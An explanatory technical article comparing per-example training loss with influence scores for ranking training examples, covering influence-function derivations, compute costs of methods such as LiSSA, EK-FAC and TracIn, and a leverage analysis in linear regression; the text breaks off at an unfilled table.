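# Can Training Loss Replace Influence Scores for Ranking Training Examples?

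## What do training loss and influence each say about a training example?

Training data attribution traces a trained model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. Its uses include diagnosing a model's failures without retraining and, as Barez, Wu and colleagues note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), detecting test data that has leaked into the training set. A standard tool is the influence score, which estimates how much the model would change if one training example were missing or carried a different weight. Influence scores take a lot of computation, while the model's loss on the same example, which measures the size of its error there, takes almost none. Ranking examples by loss would therefore save computation, but whether it works depends on what the ranking is for.

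Suppose a team has 50,000 labelled photographs but only has time to check 500. It could rank the photographs by loss or by influence and check the top 500. Loss and influence measure different things, and neither directly measures whether a label is wrong.

### Loss and the leave-one-out effect

The per-example loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct label. If a photograph is labeled "dog", the loss is about 0.1 when the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when it gives "dog" a probability of 0.01. Computing the loss takes one forward pass, which means running the photograph through the model once.

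Training loss measures how poorly the current model fits an example. The leave-one-out effect is the change in a model's loss or prediction when someone retrains it without one training example. An example can have a high loss but a small effect. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a review of research on memorisation, point out that a hard example may or may not have a large effect on the model's fit to it; mislabelled data often does, but a badly taken image can be hard without having much effect.

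Measuring leave-one-out effects directly requires one retraining per photograph, and in practice many more, because two training runs on identical data give different models. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on attribution for large datasets, used 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of removing 50 examples. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models, each missing a different example.

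### The influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought a technique from robust statistics into modern machine learning. The technique estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining, using the gradient of the loss on an example and the Hessian of the training loss. The gradient contains one number per model parameter, the rate at which the loss on that example rises as the parameter increases. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters, and it describes how sharply that loss curves around the parameters' trained values.

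The derivation starts from parameters θ̂ that minimize the average loss L over n training examples. Give one example z a little extra weight ε. At the minimum the pulls of all the examples on the parameters cancel, and the extra weight upsets the balance by ε times the gradient on z. The parameters move until the curvature of the training loss restores the balance, which happens after a displacement of −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). Deleting z amounts to setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying the displacement by the gradient on some example z′ then gives the predicted change in the loss on z′:

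$$L(z',\hat\theta_{-z})-L(z',\hat\theta)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z',\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

A positive value means that removing z raises the loss on z′, so z was helping. The sign convention differs between papers. Koh and Liang put a minus in front because they describe adding weight to z, while *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) uses the sign for removal.

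The factors are easiest to read from right to left. ∇L(z) is the pull that z exerts on the parameters, which is almost zero for a photograph that the model already labels correctly with near certainty. H⁻¹ converts this pull into a change in the parameters. The change is small in directions that would raise the loss on many other examples, but even a weak pull causes a large change in directions that hardly affect the rest of the data. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points. ∇L(z′) determines how much the change affects the loss on z′.

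An example's loss is related to the size of its gradient. In logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the length of the gradient is (1 − p) times the length of the input, where p is the probability of the correct label. The loss is −log p, so both grow as p falls. Koh and Liang tested what the 1 − p factor and the inverse Hessian contribute to influence by leaving each out of the formula, using a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the 1 − p factor, many well-fitted images received high influence when their true influence was close to zero. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 came out as helpful for a test 7 and every training 1 as harmful, when in fact many of the harmful images were 7s. A ranking by loss therefore partly reflects the gradient's size but doesn't account for the Hessian.

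### Effects on the same example and on other examples

The formula allows z′ to be any example, and this choice affects the comparison with loss more than any other part of the formula. Self-influence is the case z′ = z, the influence of a training example on the model's loss on that same example. The same gradient then appears on both sides of the inverse Hessian, so self-influence cannot be negative if the training loss curves upward in every direction. This means that, to a first approximation, deleting an example never improves the model's fit to it. Cross-influence is the influence of a training example on the loss or prediction for a different example, and it can be positive or negative.

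The 50,000 photographs have one self-influence ranking and a separate cross-influence ranking for each prediction to be explained. Loss gives a single order, computed without reference to any z′, so it cannot match all of these rankings, which disagree with one another. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) searched the image collection ImageNet for cases in which the model had memorized a training image and that image also noticeably raised accuracy on one test image. They found 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 depended in this way on a single training image. A list sorted by loss cannot link a training image to a particular test image. Loss is therefore a candidate substitute only for self-influence, until an experiment shows otherwise.

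Self-influence is a reasonable score for the person with 500 photographs to check. Koh and Liang used it to choose which emails a human should inspect for wrong spam labels, partly because it needs no test set. *TICDA* (Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues, 2026) also uses it to find label errors, in this case for models that predict from labelled table rows supplied as input. To decide which rows to discard, it instead ranks them by average influence on a validation set. In the linear model that *TICDA* fits for this purpose, self-influence is the squared residual multiplied by the leverage, whereas loss depends only on the residual. The residual is the gap between a row's target and its prediction, and the leverage is how strongly the fitted prediction responds to that row's own target.

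Self-influence has a relative that uses retraining in place of gradients. The memorization score is the probability that models trained with an example label it correctly, minus the same probability for models trained without it:

$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i]-\Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

If 95% of the models trained with a photograph label it correctly, and 20% of those trained without it do, its score is 0.75. Feldman and Zhang estimated the scores by training thousands of models (2,000 for ImageNet, 4,000 for the smaller image set CIFAR-100), each on a random 70% of the data. Each image is then in the training data of only some models, so comparing the models trained with and without it gives its score, and the same set of models works for every image. Because every model also lacks 30% of the data, the estimate is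 a smoothed version of the definition. About 32% of ImageNet images scored 0.3 or more, and the high-scoring images were a mixture of atypical and mislabelled ones.

Ordinary training fits 95–100% of the training set, so the final model usually labels a memorized photograph correctly, and its loss on that photograph may be small. The photograph counts as memorized because models trained without it get it wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) uses training loss to measure memorization, but also reports a retraining-based score, in units of loss, for a rare digit in its data. That score averaged 2.41, far above the typical training loss in those experiments. Usynin and colleagues point out more generally that loss and gradient size often correlate with memorization but do not directly estimate self-influence.

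### What influence functions approximate in a neural network

The derivation above assumes that the training loss has one minimum and that training reached it. Regularized logistic regression meets both conditions, and on Koh and Liang's digit data its predicted leave-one-out effects closely matched the actual ones. They also reported a correlation of 0.86 for a small convolutional network, but after each deletion they continued training from the existing parameters instead of retraining from scratch.

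Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, showed how much such choices matter. They split the discrepancy between influence estimates and retraining from scratch into five parts:

- the warm-start gap: a network retrained from its current parameters ends up somewhere different from one retrained from random ones;
- the proximity gap: practitioners add a damping term to make the Hessian invertible, and this holds the parameters near their old values;
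- the non-convergence gap: training usually stops early, so retraining also picks up the effect of training for longer;
- linearization error, from treating a curved response as a straight line;
- solver error, from inverting the Hessian only approximately.

The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the discrepancy in every neural network they tried. None of these is a computational mistake. They arise because the influence function approximates a different quantity, which Bae and colleagues named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). With θˢ for the trained parameters, it is the θ that minimizes

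$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),\,f(\theta^{s},x_i)\big)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^{s}\rVert^{2}$$

Here f(θ, xᵢ) is the network's output on training input xᵢ, and Dᵢ measures how far that output is from the original network's output. The middle term rewards a higher loss on the deleted example z, and the last term, weighted by λ, keeps the parameters close to their original values. The PBRF thus undoes the trained network's fit to one example while changing everything else as little as possible, whereas retraining from scratch does not penalize changes to the original outputs or parameters.

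Bae and colleagues deleted random training examples one at a time and compared the change in test loss estimated by influence with the change under each procedure. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the two on MNIST digits, where 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed rankings.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the trained parameters | PBRF |
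|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The experiments used only 20 deletions per model, so the differences within a column mean little, but the difference between the first and last columns is too large to be explained by the small sample. The experiments measured cross-influence on test loss, so they don't show how well self-influence tracks retraining. A single retrained model is also a noisy target. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. It recovers influence functions as a limiting case of differentiating through the training run step by step, without assuming a single minimum. Influence scores may therefore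 still have some connection with the effects of retraining when those effects are averaged over many runs.

So for a neural network, whether loss agrees with influence scores and whether it agrees with retraining are separate questions. An experiment showing that loss agrees with influence scores means loss can replace a compute-intensive calculation, but it doesn't show whether either ranking predicts the effect of deleting an example. Loss might also predict the results of retraining even if it matches influence scores poorly.

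### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Spearman correlation uses every example. If d is the difference between an example's places in two rankings of n examples without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). Top-k recall uses only the top of the list. Here it is the share of the k truly highest-ranked examples that the ranking that takes less compute also puts in its first k places. Ten invented examples show how much the two measures can differ.

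| Example | Place by influence | Place in cheap ranking X | Place in cheap ranking Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| F | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| G | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| H | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| I | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| J | 10 | 10 | 3 |

Ranking X has a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with influence, but its top-2 recall is 0% because its top two examples are C and D, while the two with the highest influence are A and B. Ranking Y has a correlation of −0.02 and a top-2 recall of 100%. Y is the better choice for someone who has time for only two examples, but X is better for someone who has time for four, because its top four are the four examples with the highest influence.

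In the photograph task, 99% of the images lie outside the top 500. Their order largely determines the Spearman correlation but doesn't matter to the person checking, so top-500 recall is more useful there. A random order scores about 1% on it. The two measures can also rank methods differently on real data. *ZOIF* (2026) compares four versions of an influence estimate that needs only forward passes against a gradient-based reference, on a language model with one billion parameters. The version with the highest overlap shared 27% of the reference's top 10,000 examples, and its Spearman correlation within that shared group was 0.29. Another version shared only 20% but had a correlation of 0.41.

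## How much cheaper is loss than influence?

How much compute loss saves depends on the influence score it replaces. Computing a gradient for every photograph takes about three times as much compute as computing every loss. Computing self-influence with the solver that Koh and Liang used takes about 150,000 times as much. Later approximations bring that ratio below ten, but they all leave something out.

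### Counting in forward passes

Ranking N training examples by loss takes N forward passes, or no extra ones if the training code logs each example's loss as it goes. The drawback of logged losses is that the weights change after every batch, so the first and last examples in an epoch (one pass through the training data) get their losses from different versions of the model. Cumulative sample loss uses these logged values, adding up each example's losses over all of training.

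A gradient also requires a backward pass, which works back from the loss to the parameters and takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. Computing gradients for all N examples therefore takes as much compute as 3N forward passes, or one epoch of training. If training lasts 100 epochs, this adds 1% to the total compute. In practice, a gradient can take more than three times as long as a forward pass, partly because training code normally sums the gradients in a batch instead of keeping them separate. Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* that gradients took up to 10.92 times as long and 5.36 times as much memory as forward passes on an image model.

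The influence function also needs the inverse Hessian. The Hessian has P² entries, which is 625 trillion for an image network with 25 million parameters, and the work of forming and inverting it grows as NP² + P³. Koh and Liang avoided this with Hessian-vector products. Software can multiply the Hessian by a vector v without ever writing the matrix down, and for one example this takes about as long as a gradient. An iterative solver called LiSSA then approximates H⁻¹v by repeating

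$$r_j = v + (I-\alpha H)\,r_{j-1}$$

where α is a small scaling factor and each step estimates H from a few random examples. When r stops changing, αHr equals v, so αr is the vector H⁻¹v. Koh and Liang averaged 10 runs of 5,000 steps on 55,000 handwritten digits, or 50,000 Hessian-vector products in all.

### Why self-influence costs so much more

To explain one prediction z′, the solver runs once, on the gradient for z′. Each training example's score is the dot product of the solver's output with that example's gradient, so one run is enough for all N examples. For self-influence, the vector v is the training example's own gradient, so the solver has to run separately for each example.

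The table applies Koh and Liang's 50,000 products to 50,000 examples and counts each product as three forward passes. The image column assumes 10,000 forward passes per second. The language-model column assumes a model with 7 billion parameters, texts of 512 tokens (word fragments), two operations per parameter per token in a forward pass, and hardware that sustains 400 trillion operations per second.

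| Score for 50,000 examples | Forward passes | Image network | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, logged during training | 0 extra | 0 | 0 |
| Loss, separate pass | 50,000 | 5 seconds | 15 minutes |
| One gradient per example | 150,000 | 15 seconds | 45 minutes |
| Influence on one prediction | 300,000 | 30 seconds | 1.5 hours |
| Self-influence | 7.5 billion | 9 days | 4.3 years |

Koh and Liang found that a single shorter run of 5,000 steps was noisier but still identified the most influential examples. A run of that length would cut the times in the last row to about a day and about five months.

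Losses also take much less storage than gradients. The 50,000 losses fit in 200 kilobytes. At two bytes per number, one gradient takes 50 megabytes for the image network and 14 gigabytes for the language model, so 50,000 gradients take 2.5 terabytes and 700 terabytes respectively. Self-influence doesn't require storing them all, since each example can be scored and its gradient discarded. Cross-influence needs the same training gradients again for every new prediction to be explained. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, point out that reading such large gradients from disk is slower than recomputing them, and that recomputing them for a whole pretraining corpus takes as much compute as pretraining. They compressed the gradients of the predictions to be explained and held hundreds of them in memory, so that one pass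 over the training data could be used for all of those predictions.

### Making the solver faster

LiSSA has a reputation for being impractical on large models, partly because its settings need tuning. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) shows how to choose the scaling factor, batch size and number of steps from the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue. With poor settings, a longer run can give worse results than a shorter one. Ko and colleagues tested whether influence functions could find the exact copy of a given image in the training data of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The copy ranked first in 45% of cases with 1,000 steps but never with 10,000, probably because errors built up.

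Other work speeds up each solve or reduces the number of examples to score. Koh, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling*, chose more representative examples for estimating the Hessian, which saved about 30% of the time and 40% of the memory. Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020), in *FASTIF*, cut a search from over two hours per prediction to about a minute and a half, with 14.7 million trainable parameters and about 390,000 training examples. They did this by scoring only the 1,000 training examples most similar to the test example, shortening the solve and using four GPUs. But even with 5,000 candidates, the filter kept only about 20% of the most influential examples, and with 50,000 it kept close to 60%. It also doesn't speed up self-influence, where the solves take up the time and there is no search to narrow.

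### Kronecker-factored Hessians

Self-influence becomes practical to compute once the inverse Hessian is in a form that can be reused for every example. *Understanding Programmatic Weak Supervision via Source-aware Influence Function* (2022) calls a separate LiSSA run for each example "intolerable" on real datasets and uses the K-FAC approximation instead.

K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and treats each layer separately. Suppose a layer has m inputs and k outputs. For one example, the gradient of its weights is the product of two short vectors, the inputs a and the gradient δ at the outputs. The layer's block of the Hessian is approximately an average over products of these gradients, and K-FAC splits that average in two:

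$$\mathbb{E}\big[(aa^\top)\otimes(\delta\delta^\top)\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]\otimes\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]\;=\;A\otimes S$$

The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The split would be exact if inputs and output gradients were independent. Because the inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, the software only has to invert an m × m matrix and a k × k matrix. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block has 280 trillion entries, while A and S together have 34 million.

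EK-FAC, the version that Grosse and colleagues applied to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, keeps the eigenvectors of A and S but measures the curvature along each resulting direction from the data. Self-influence is then, up to the factor 1/N, a plain sum:

$$\sum_i \frac{\tilde g_i^{\,2}}{\Lambda_i+\lambda}$$

Here g̃ᵢ is the example's gradient along direction i, Λᵢ is the curvature in that direction and λ is the damping term. The only work beyond computing the gradient is expressing it in the new directions. If the code converts a and δ before multiplying them together, this takes m/k + k/m forward passes, which is 2 for a square layer and 4.25 for a layer with one side four times as wide as the other. Self-influence then takes roughly five to seven forward passes per example. For the language model in the table, this is under two hours, plus the time to fit A, S and Λ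 once, instead of 4.3 years.

In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) spent 1.17 hours on the fitting for a language model with only about 1.6 million parameters in the layers they analysed. The stored matrices take 3 to 5.25 times as much space as the weights they describe, or 42 to 74 gigabytes for 7 billion parameters. Bao and colleagues also timed several methods at scoring 500 training examples for one prediction, using conjugate gradient, another iterative solver, as the reference.

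| Method | Set-up | Time per prediction | Spearman correlation with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient | none | 914 seconds | (reference) |
| LiSSA | none | 1.25 hours | 0.52 |
| EK-FAC | 1.17 hours | 3.6 seconds | 0.61 |
| Dot product of gradients, no Hessian | none | 5.8 seconds | 0.22 |

EK-FAC takes less total time than conjugate gradient for five or more predictions. A correlation of 0.61 still leaves many examples in a different order, and it was measured on cross-influence scores, so it doesn't show how accurate EK-FAC is for self-influence. Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as LiSSA when they compared both with the PBRF, but on language models they covered only the multilayer perceptron layers, not attention.

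### TracIn and last-layer influence

TracIn does without the Hessian altogether. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, begin from what happens in a single training step. A step on example z with learning rate η moves the weights by −η∇L(z), which lowers the loss on z′ by about η∇L(z)·∇L(z′). Adding up every step on z would give its total contribution, but that means replaying the whole of training. TracIn uses K saved checkpoints instead, where wᵢ stands for the weights at checkpoint i:

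$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\eta_i\,\nabla L(w_i,z)\cdot\nabla L(w_i,z')$$

For self-influence, each term is the squared length of the example's gradient multiplied by the learning rate. Computing the scores for N examples at K checkpoints takes about as much compute as 3KN forward passes, so ten checkpoints take 30 times as much as one pass for the losses. Public models often come with only the final checkpoint, which tends to be a poor choice because the gradients are small by then. On handwritten digits, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did.

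TracIn leaves out the "resistance" of the other training examples, so its scores don't estimate the effect of deleting an example. If a photograph appears twice in the training set, deleting one copy may change almost nothing, but TracIn still counts both copies as lowering the loss.

In *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021) timed self-influence on a tenth of the MNIST digits, using a network with 800,000 parameters and random labels on 20% of the images. Their own method, Arnoldi, finds the directions of highest curvature once and ignores the rest. Average precision measures how near the top the ranking places the wrong labels, with a maximum of 100.

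| Method | Scoring time | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| LiSSA, 10 steps | 4,900 seconds | 95.0 |
| TracIn, last checkpoint | 5 seconds | 94.0 |
| TracIn, 10 checkpoints | 42 seconds | 98.7 |
| Arnoldi, 10 directions | 0.2 seconds after 353 of set-up | 84.0 |
| Arnoldi, 100 directions | 1.9 seconds | 92.9 |

Based on the number of operations, ten LiSSA steps should take about ten times as long as a gradient, but the measured ratio was nearly 1,000. This is probably because gradients for many images can run in parallel, while each LiSSA run has to go step by step. Leaving out the Hessian hardly hurt at finding wrong labels, but gradient length could do well at that task and still rank the other images quite differently from self-influence. Arnoldi's weakness is that it drops the directions of low curvature, to which the inverse Hessian gives most weight. In Bao and colleagues' comparison,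 its correlation with the reference was only 0.07.

Calculating influence for the last layer only also reduces compute. The gradient there is the error in the predicted probabilities multiplied by the layer's inputs, and a forward pass already produces both, so last-layer scores take little more compute than losses. The layer's Hessian is also small enough to invert directly. But the earlier layers may hold much of what the model learned from an example. Feldman and Zhang found that last-layer estimates can differ from those for the full model. Schioppa and colleagues tested a translation model with deliberately scrambled sentence pairs, and average precision fell from 54.4 to 28.5 when they used only the last three decoder layers. They saw no such drop on an image model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, so the top layers may be enough after fine-tuning.

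### Mirrored Influence

Ko and colleagues reduce the number of gradients by reversing the question. Instead of asking how training on z affects the loss on z′, they ask how training on z′ would affect the loss on z. The influence function gives the same answer both ways because the Hessian is symmetric. Their algorithm, Forward-INF, has three steps:

1. Starting from the trained model, take a few gradient steps that raise the loss on z′.
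2. Run every training example through both the original and the altered model.
3. Rank the training examples by how much their loss changed.

For one prediction, this takes about 2N forward passes and a few gradients, while computing gradients alone takes the equivalent of about 3N. If the original losses are already saved, it needs only about N forward passes. The measured savings were much larger. In the search for copied CIFAR-10 images, Forward-INF took 0.3 minutes per image and always ranked the copy first, while TracIn with one checkpoint took 12 minutes and ranked it first 2% of the time.

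The reversal holds less reliably for actual retraining than for the formula. In logistic regression, the Spearman correlation between the two directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.90 on three image sets. For a neural network, Ko and colleagues compared only groups of examples with different shares of wrong labels, because noise between training runs hid the effects of single examples. Forward-INF doesn't compute an inverse Hessian either. With one small step, the change in loss is proportional to the dot product of the two gradients, which is TracIn with a single checkpoint.

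Self-influence removes the computational advantage, because every training example then needs its own altered model. Ko and colleagues still used it to look for wrong labels. They took 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, assigned random classes to 20% of them and trained a network for 100 epochs. They report that checking the images in order of Forward-INF score found over 80% of the mislabelled ones within the first 300, whereas with influence functions they had to check 75% of the images. Since 80% of the 400 randomly labelled images is 320, the first figure is possible only if some random labels happened to be correct. About one in ten would be, and even then nearly all of the first 300 images must have been mislabelled. Because the comparison was with influence functions, it doesn't show whether ranking by loss would have done as well.

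### How far the gap has narrowed

Methods from 2025 and 2026 have mostly reduced storage and the time per prediction. *LoRIF* builds on LoGRA, which shrinks each layer's gradient by compressing the two vectors that form it. *LoRIF* stores the compressed gradient as a product of thin matrices. On models with up to 70 billion parameters, it needs 2.3 to 20 times less space than LoGRA and processes each prediction 1.3 to 20 times faster, at similar quality. *ATHENA* (2026) uses LoGRA's compression to select training data for robot models with billions of parameters, without holding a full gradient in memory.

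Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, go further by projecting each gradient onto a limited set of directions and storing only the sign of each coordinate, plus a few scaling factors. Each example then takes less than 16 kilobytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for a full gradient from a model with 8 billion parameters, so 50,000 examples fit in 800 megabytes. On models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the rankings were competitive with those of methods that used over 100 times as much storage. They measured the rankings against uncompressed EK-FAC influence, so any errors in EK-FAC carry over into the comparison.

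All of these compression methods still need a backward pass for every training example, so their minimum compute is still about three times that of a separate loss pass, or five to seven times with EK-FAC. For 50,000 photographs and one trained network, the difference is well under a minute after set-up, which is little reason to prefer loss. For a pretraining corpus the difference is very large, but even a separate loss pass takes a lot of compute, about a third of that needed for one pass of training. At that scale, only losses logged during training take almost no extra compute.

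## When does the mathematics make the two rankings agree?

Ranking by loss saves compute, but it is useful only if it gives roughly the same order as influence. For linear regression, the fitted model gives the exact effect of deleting an example, without retraining. This effect equals the example's loss multiplied by a factor that depends only on its leverage. Loss therefore gives the same order as influence when leverage is the same for every example, or when it rises with loss.

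### Residual and leverage

Suppose a model predicts the price of a house as the average recorded price in its district. This is a linear regression with one input per district, equal to 1 for houses in that district and 0 for others. The residual e is the recorded price minus the predicted price, and the loss is e². The leverage h of a house is how much its predicted price rises when its own recorded price rises by £1. In a district with 50 houses, adding £1,000 to one recorded price adds £20 to the average, so each house has a leverage of 0.02. In a district with two houses, each has a leverage of 0.5. A house alone in its district has a leverage of 1, because its predicted price always equals its recorded price.

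In general, if x is the example's input and the rows of the matrix X are all the training inputs, the leverage is

$$h = x^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x$$

The targets don't appear in this formula, so leverage contains no information about whether a target is correct. It measures how unusual an input is compared with the rest. Without regularization, leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all the training examples add up to the number of parameters. With 500 parameters and 50,000 examples, the average is 0.01.

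### The effect of deleting an example

Deleting an example multiplies its residual by 1/(1 − h). Suppose we train the model without the example, then add the example back with the model's prediction as its target. Refitting changes nothing, because the example has no error and the model already fits the others as well as it can. If we then change the target to its recorded value, it moves by the leave-one-out residual e₋, which is the error on the example of a model trained without it. The fitted prediction moves by h times that amount, which leaves a residual of e = (1 − h)e₋.

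For example, if the two houses in a district have recorded prices of £300,000 and £340,000, the prediction is £320,000 and the more expensive house has a residual of £20,000. Removing that house from the training data lowers the prediction to £300,000 and doubles the error on that house to £40,000, as expected with a leverage of 0.5.

The exact rise in loss is e₋² − e². Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, compare it with two estimates:

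$$\text{influence function: } 2e^2h \qquad \text{Newton step: } \frac{2e^2h}{1-h} \qquad \text{exact: } \frac{e^2(2h-h^2)}{(1-h)^2}$$

The influence function estimate comes from the general formula for self-influence, which is the product of the gradient, the inverse Hessian and the gradient. Here the gradient of the example's loss is −2ex and the Hessian of the summed loss is 2XᵀX, so the product is 2e²h. That Hessian still includes the removed example's contribution. The Newton step subtracts it, which divides the estimate by 1 − h. The Newton estimate still treats the example's loss as linear in the parameters, and adding the missing curvature term, e²h²/(1 − h)², gives the exact result.

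All three are the loss e² times a multiplier:

| Leverage | Influence function | Newton step | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.222 | 0.235 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.90 | 1.8 | 18 | 99 |

At low leverage the three hardly differ. Near a leverage of 1 the influence function misses almost all of the effect.

### Two examples in the wrong order

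Suppose example A has an unusual input that the model fits well, with a leverage of 0.9 and a residual of 0.2, while example B has an ordinary input that the model fits badly, with a leverage of 0.05 and a residual of 1.

| | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.04 | 1 | B |
| Influence function | 0.072 | 0.100 | B |
| Newton step | 0.72 | 0.105 | A |
| Exact leave-one-out change | 3.96 | 0.108 | A |

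Loss and the influence function both rank B above A here, which is the wrong order for retraining. B has 25 times the loss of A, and A's leverage, at 18 times B's, is not quite enough to reverse the order by influence. But A's exact multiplier is about 900 times B's, so deleting A matters far more. In general, loss and the influence function disagree about a pair when the example with the lower loss has the higher leverage, and the ratio of their leverages is larger than the ratio of their losses.

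The influence function fails on A because it extrapolates from a tiny change in weight. If A's weight falls from 1 to 0.5, its residual rises only from 0.2 to 0.36. At a weight of 0.1 the residual is 1.05, and at zero it is 2. More than half of the increase comes from removing the last tenth of the weight, so the slope at full weight barely reflects it.

If the training data contain a second copy of A, A ranks below B on the exact measure as well as on loss. Each copy has a leverage of 0.47 and a loss of 0.011. Deleting one copy raises the loss on it by only 0.029, compared with 3.96 when A has no duplicate. The duplicate reduces A's loss by a factor of less than four, but it reduces the effect of deleting A by a factor of 137.

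The held-out loss, from a model that did not train on the example, is a better guide in this case. It equals e₋², which is 4 for A and 1.11 for B, so it ranks A first. The exact effect, e₋²(2h − h²), still depends on leverage, but the factor 2h − h² never exceeds 1 and changes little once leverage is high. Computing held-out losses for every example takes several training runs, as in cross-validation, which removes much of the saving in compute.

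A penalty on the size of the parameters limits how far the formulas can diverge, because it adds a constant λ to the diagonal of XᵀX, which lowers every leverage. The derivation of the exact effect still holds. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) proved a related result in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* for models with convex losses, including logistic regression. Apart from error terms that shrink quickly as the penalty grows, the actual effect of a deletion on the deleted data's own loss is at least the influence estimate and at most 1 + 3s/2 + s²/2 times that estimate, where s is the largest curvature of the training loss divided by the penalty strength. With s = 9, leverage cannot exceed 0.9 and the limit is 55, exactly the ratio of 3.96 to 0.072 for A.

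Influence estimates that are all too small by the same factor still rank examples correctly. For each of five datasets, Koh and colleagues removed 1,700 groups of examples in turn and retrained a logistic regression each time. The estimates were often far too small, but their Spearman correlations with the actual effects were between 0.89 and 0.99. Each group contained between 0.25% and 25% of the data, so the experiment did not test single examples. Koh and colleagues also made the ranking fail on artificial data by choosing points that differed in how many other points lay in the same direction.

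### How much does leverage have to vary?

On a log scale, the product of loss and leverage becomes a sum:

$$\log(\text{influence}) = \log(\text{loss}) + \log(\text{leverage}) + \log 2$$

The constant log 2 doesn't affect the ranking. If loss and leverage are independent, the correlation between log loss and log influence is S/√(S² + T²), where S is the standard deviation of log loss and T is that of log leverage. The correlation is 0.71 when S and T are equal and 0.89 when T is half of S.

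A correlation c between log loss and log leverage changes this to

$$\frac{S + cT}{\sqrt{S^2+T^2+2cST}}$$

| Spread of log leverage relative to log loss | c = −0.5 | c = 0 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Double | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.76 |

A correlation of 0.89 still allows many errors at the top of the list. Suppose that log loss and log leverage are independent and normally distributed. In a set of 50,000 photographs, the 500 with the highest loss would include about 53% of the 500 most influential if log leverage has half the standard deviation of log loss, and about 27% if the standard deviations are equal.

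How much leverage varies depends on the inputs. If ten inputs and the noise in the targets all follow normal distributions, log leverage varies only about a fifth as much as log loss, and the correlation between loss and influence is 0.98. Adding more normally distributed inputs makes leverage vary even less. Leverage varies far more when some kinds of example are rare. In the house-price model, leverage ranges from 0.5 for a house in a district with 2 houses to 0.005 for one in a district with 200.

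More data does not necessarily help. Dorseuil and colleagues calculated the expected effect of deleting one fixed example from a linear regression when the other inputs are random draws from a normal distribution. To a first approximation it is

$$\frac{2\varepsilon^2\,\bar h}{n-p}$$

where n is the number of examples and p the number of parameters. The error ε is the distance of the target from the true regression line, and h̄ measures how far the input lies from the centre of the distribution. A larger n divides every example's effect by the same number. This brings the influence function, the Newton step and the exact effect closer together, because all leverages become small. It does not bring any of them closer to loss, which still lacks the factor h̄.

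### Why high leverage can hide a large error

Independence between loss and leverage is often too generous an assumption for linear regression. An example with high leverage draws the fitted prediction towards its own target, so its residual tends to be small. If the model is correct and the noise has the same variance σ² everywhere, the expected loss on a training example is σ²(1 − h). Loss then tends to fall with leverage, while the exact effect of deletion tends to rise:

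| Leverage | Expected loss | Expected influence estimate | Expected exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|
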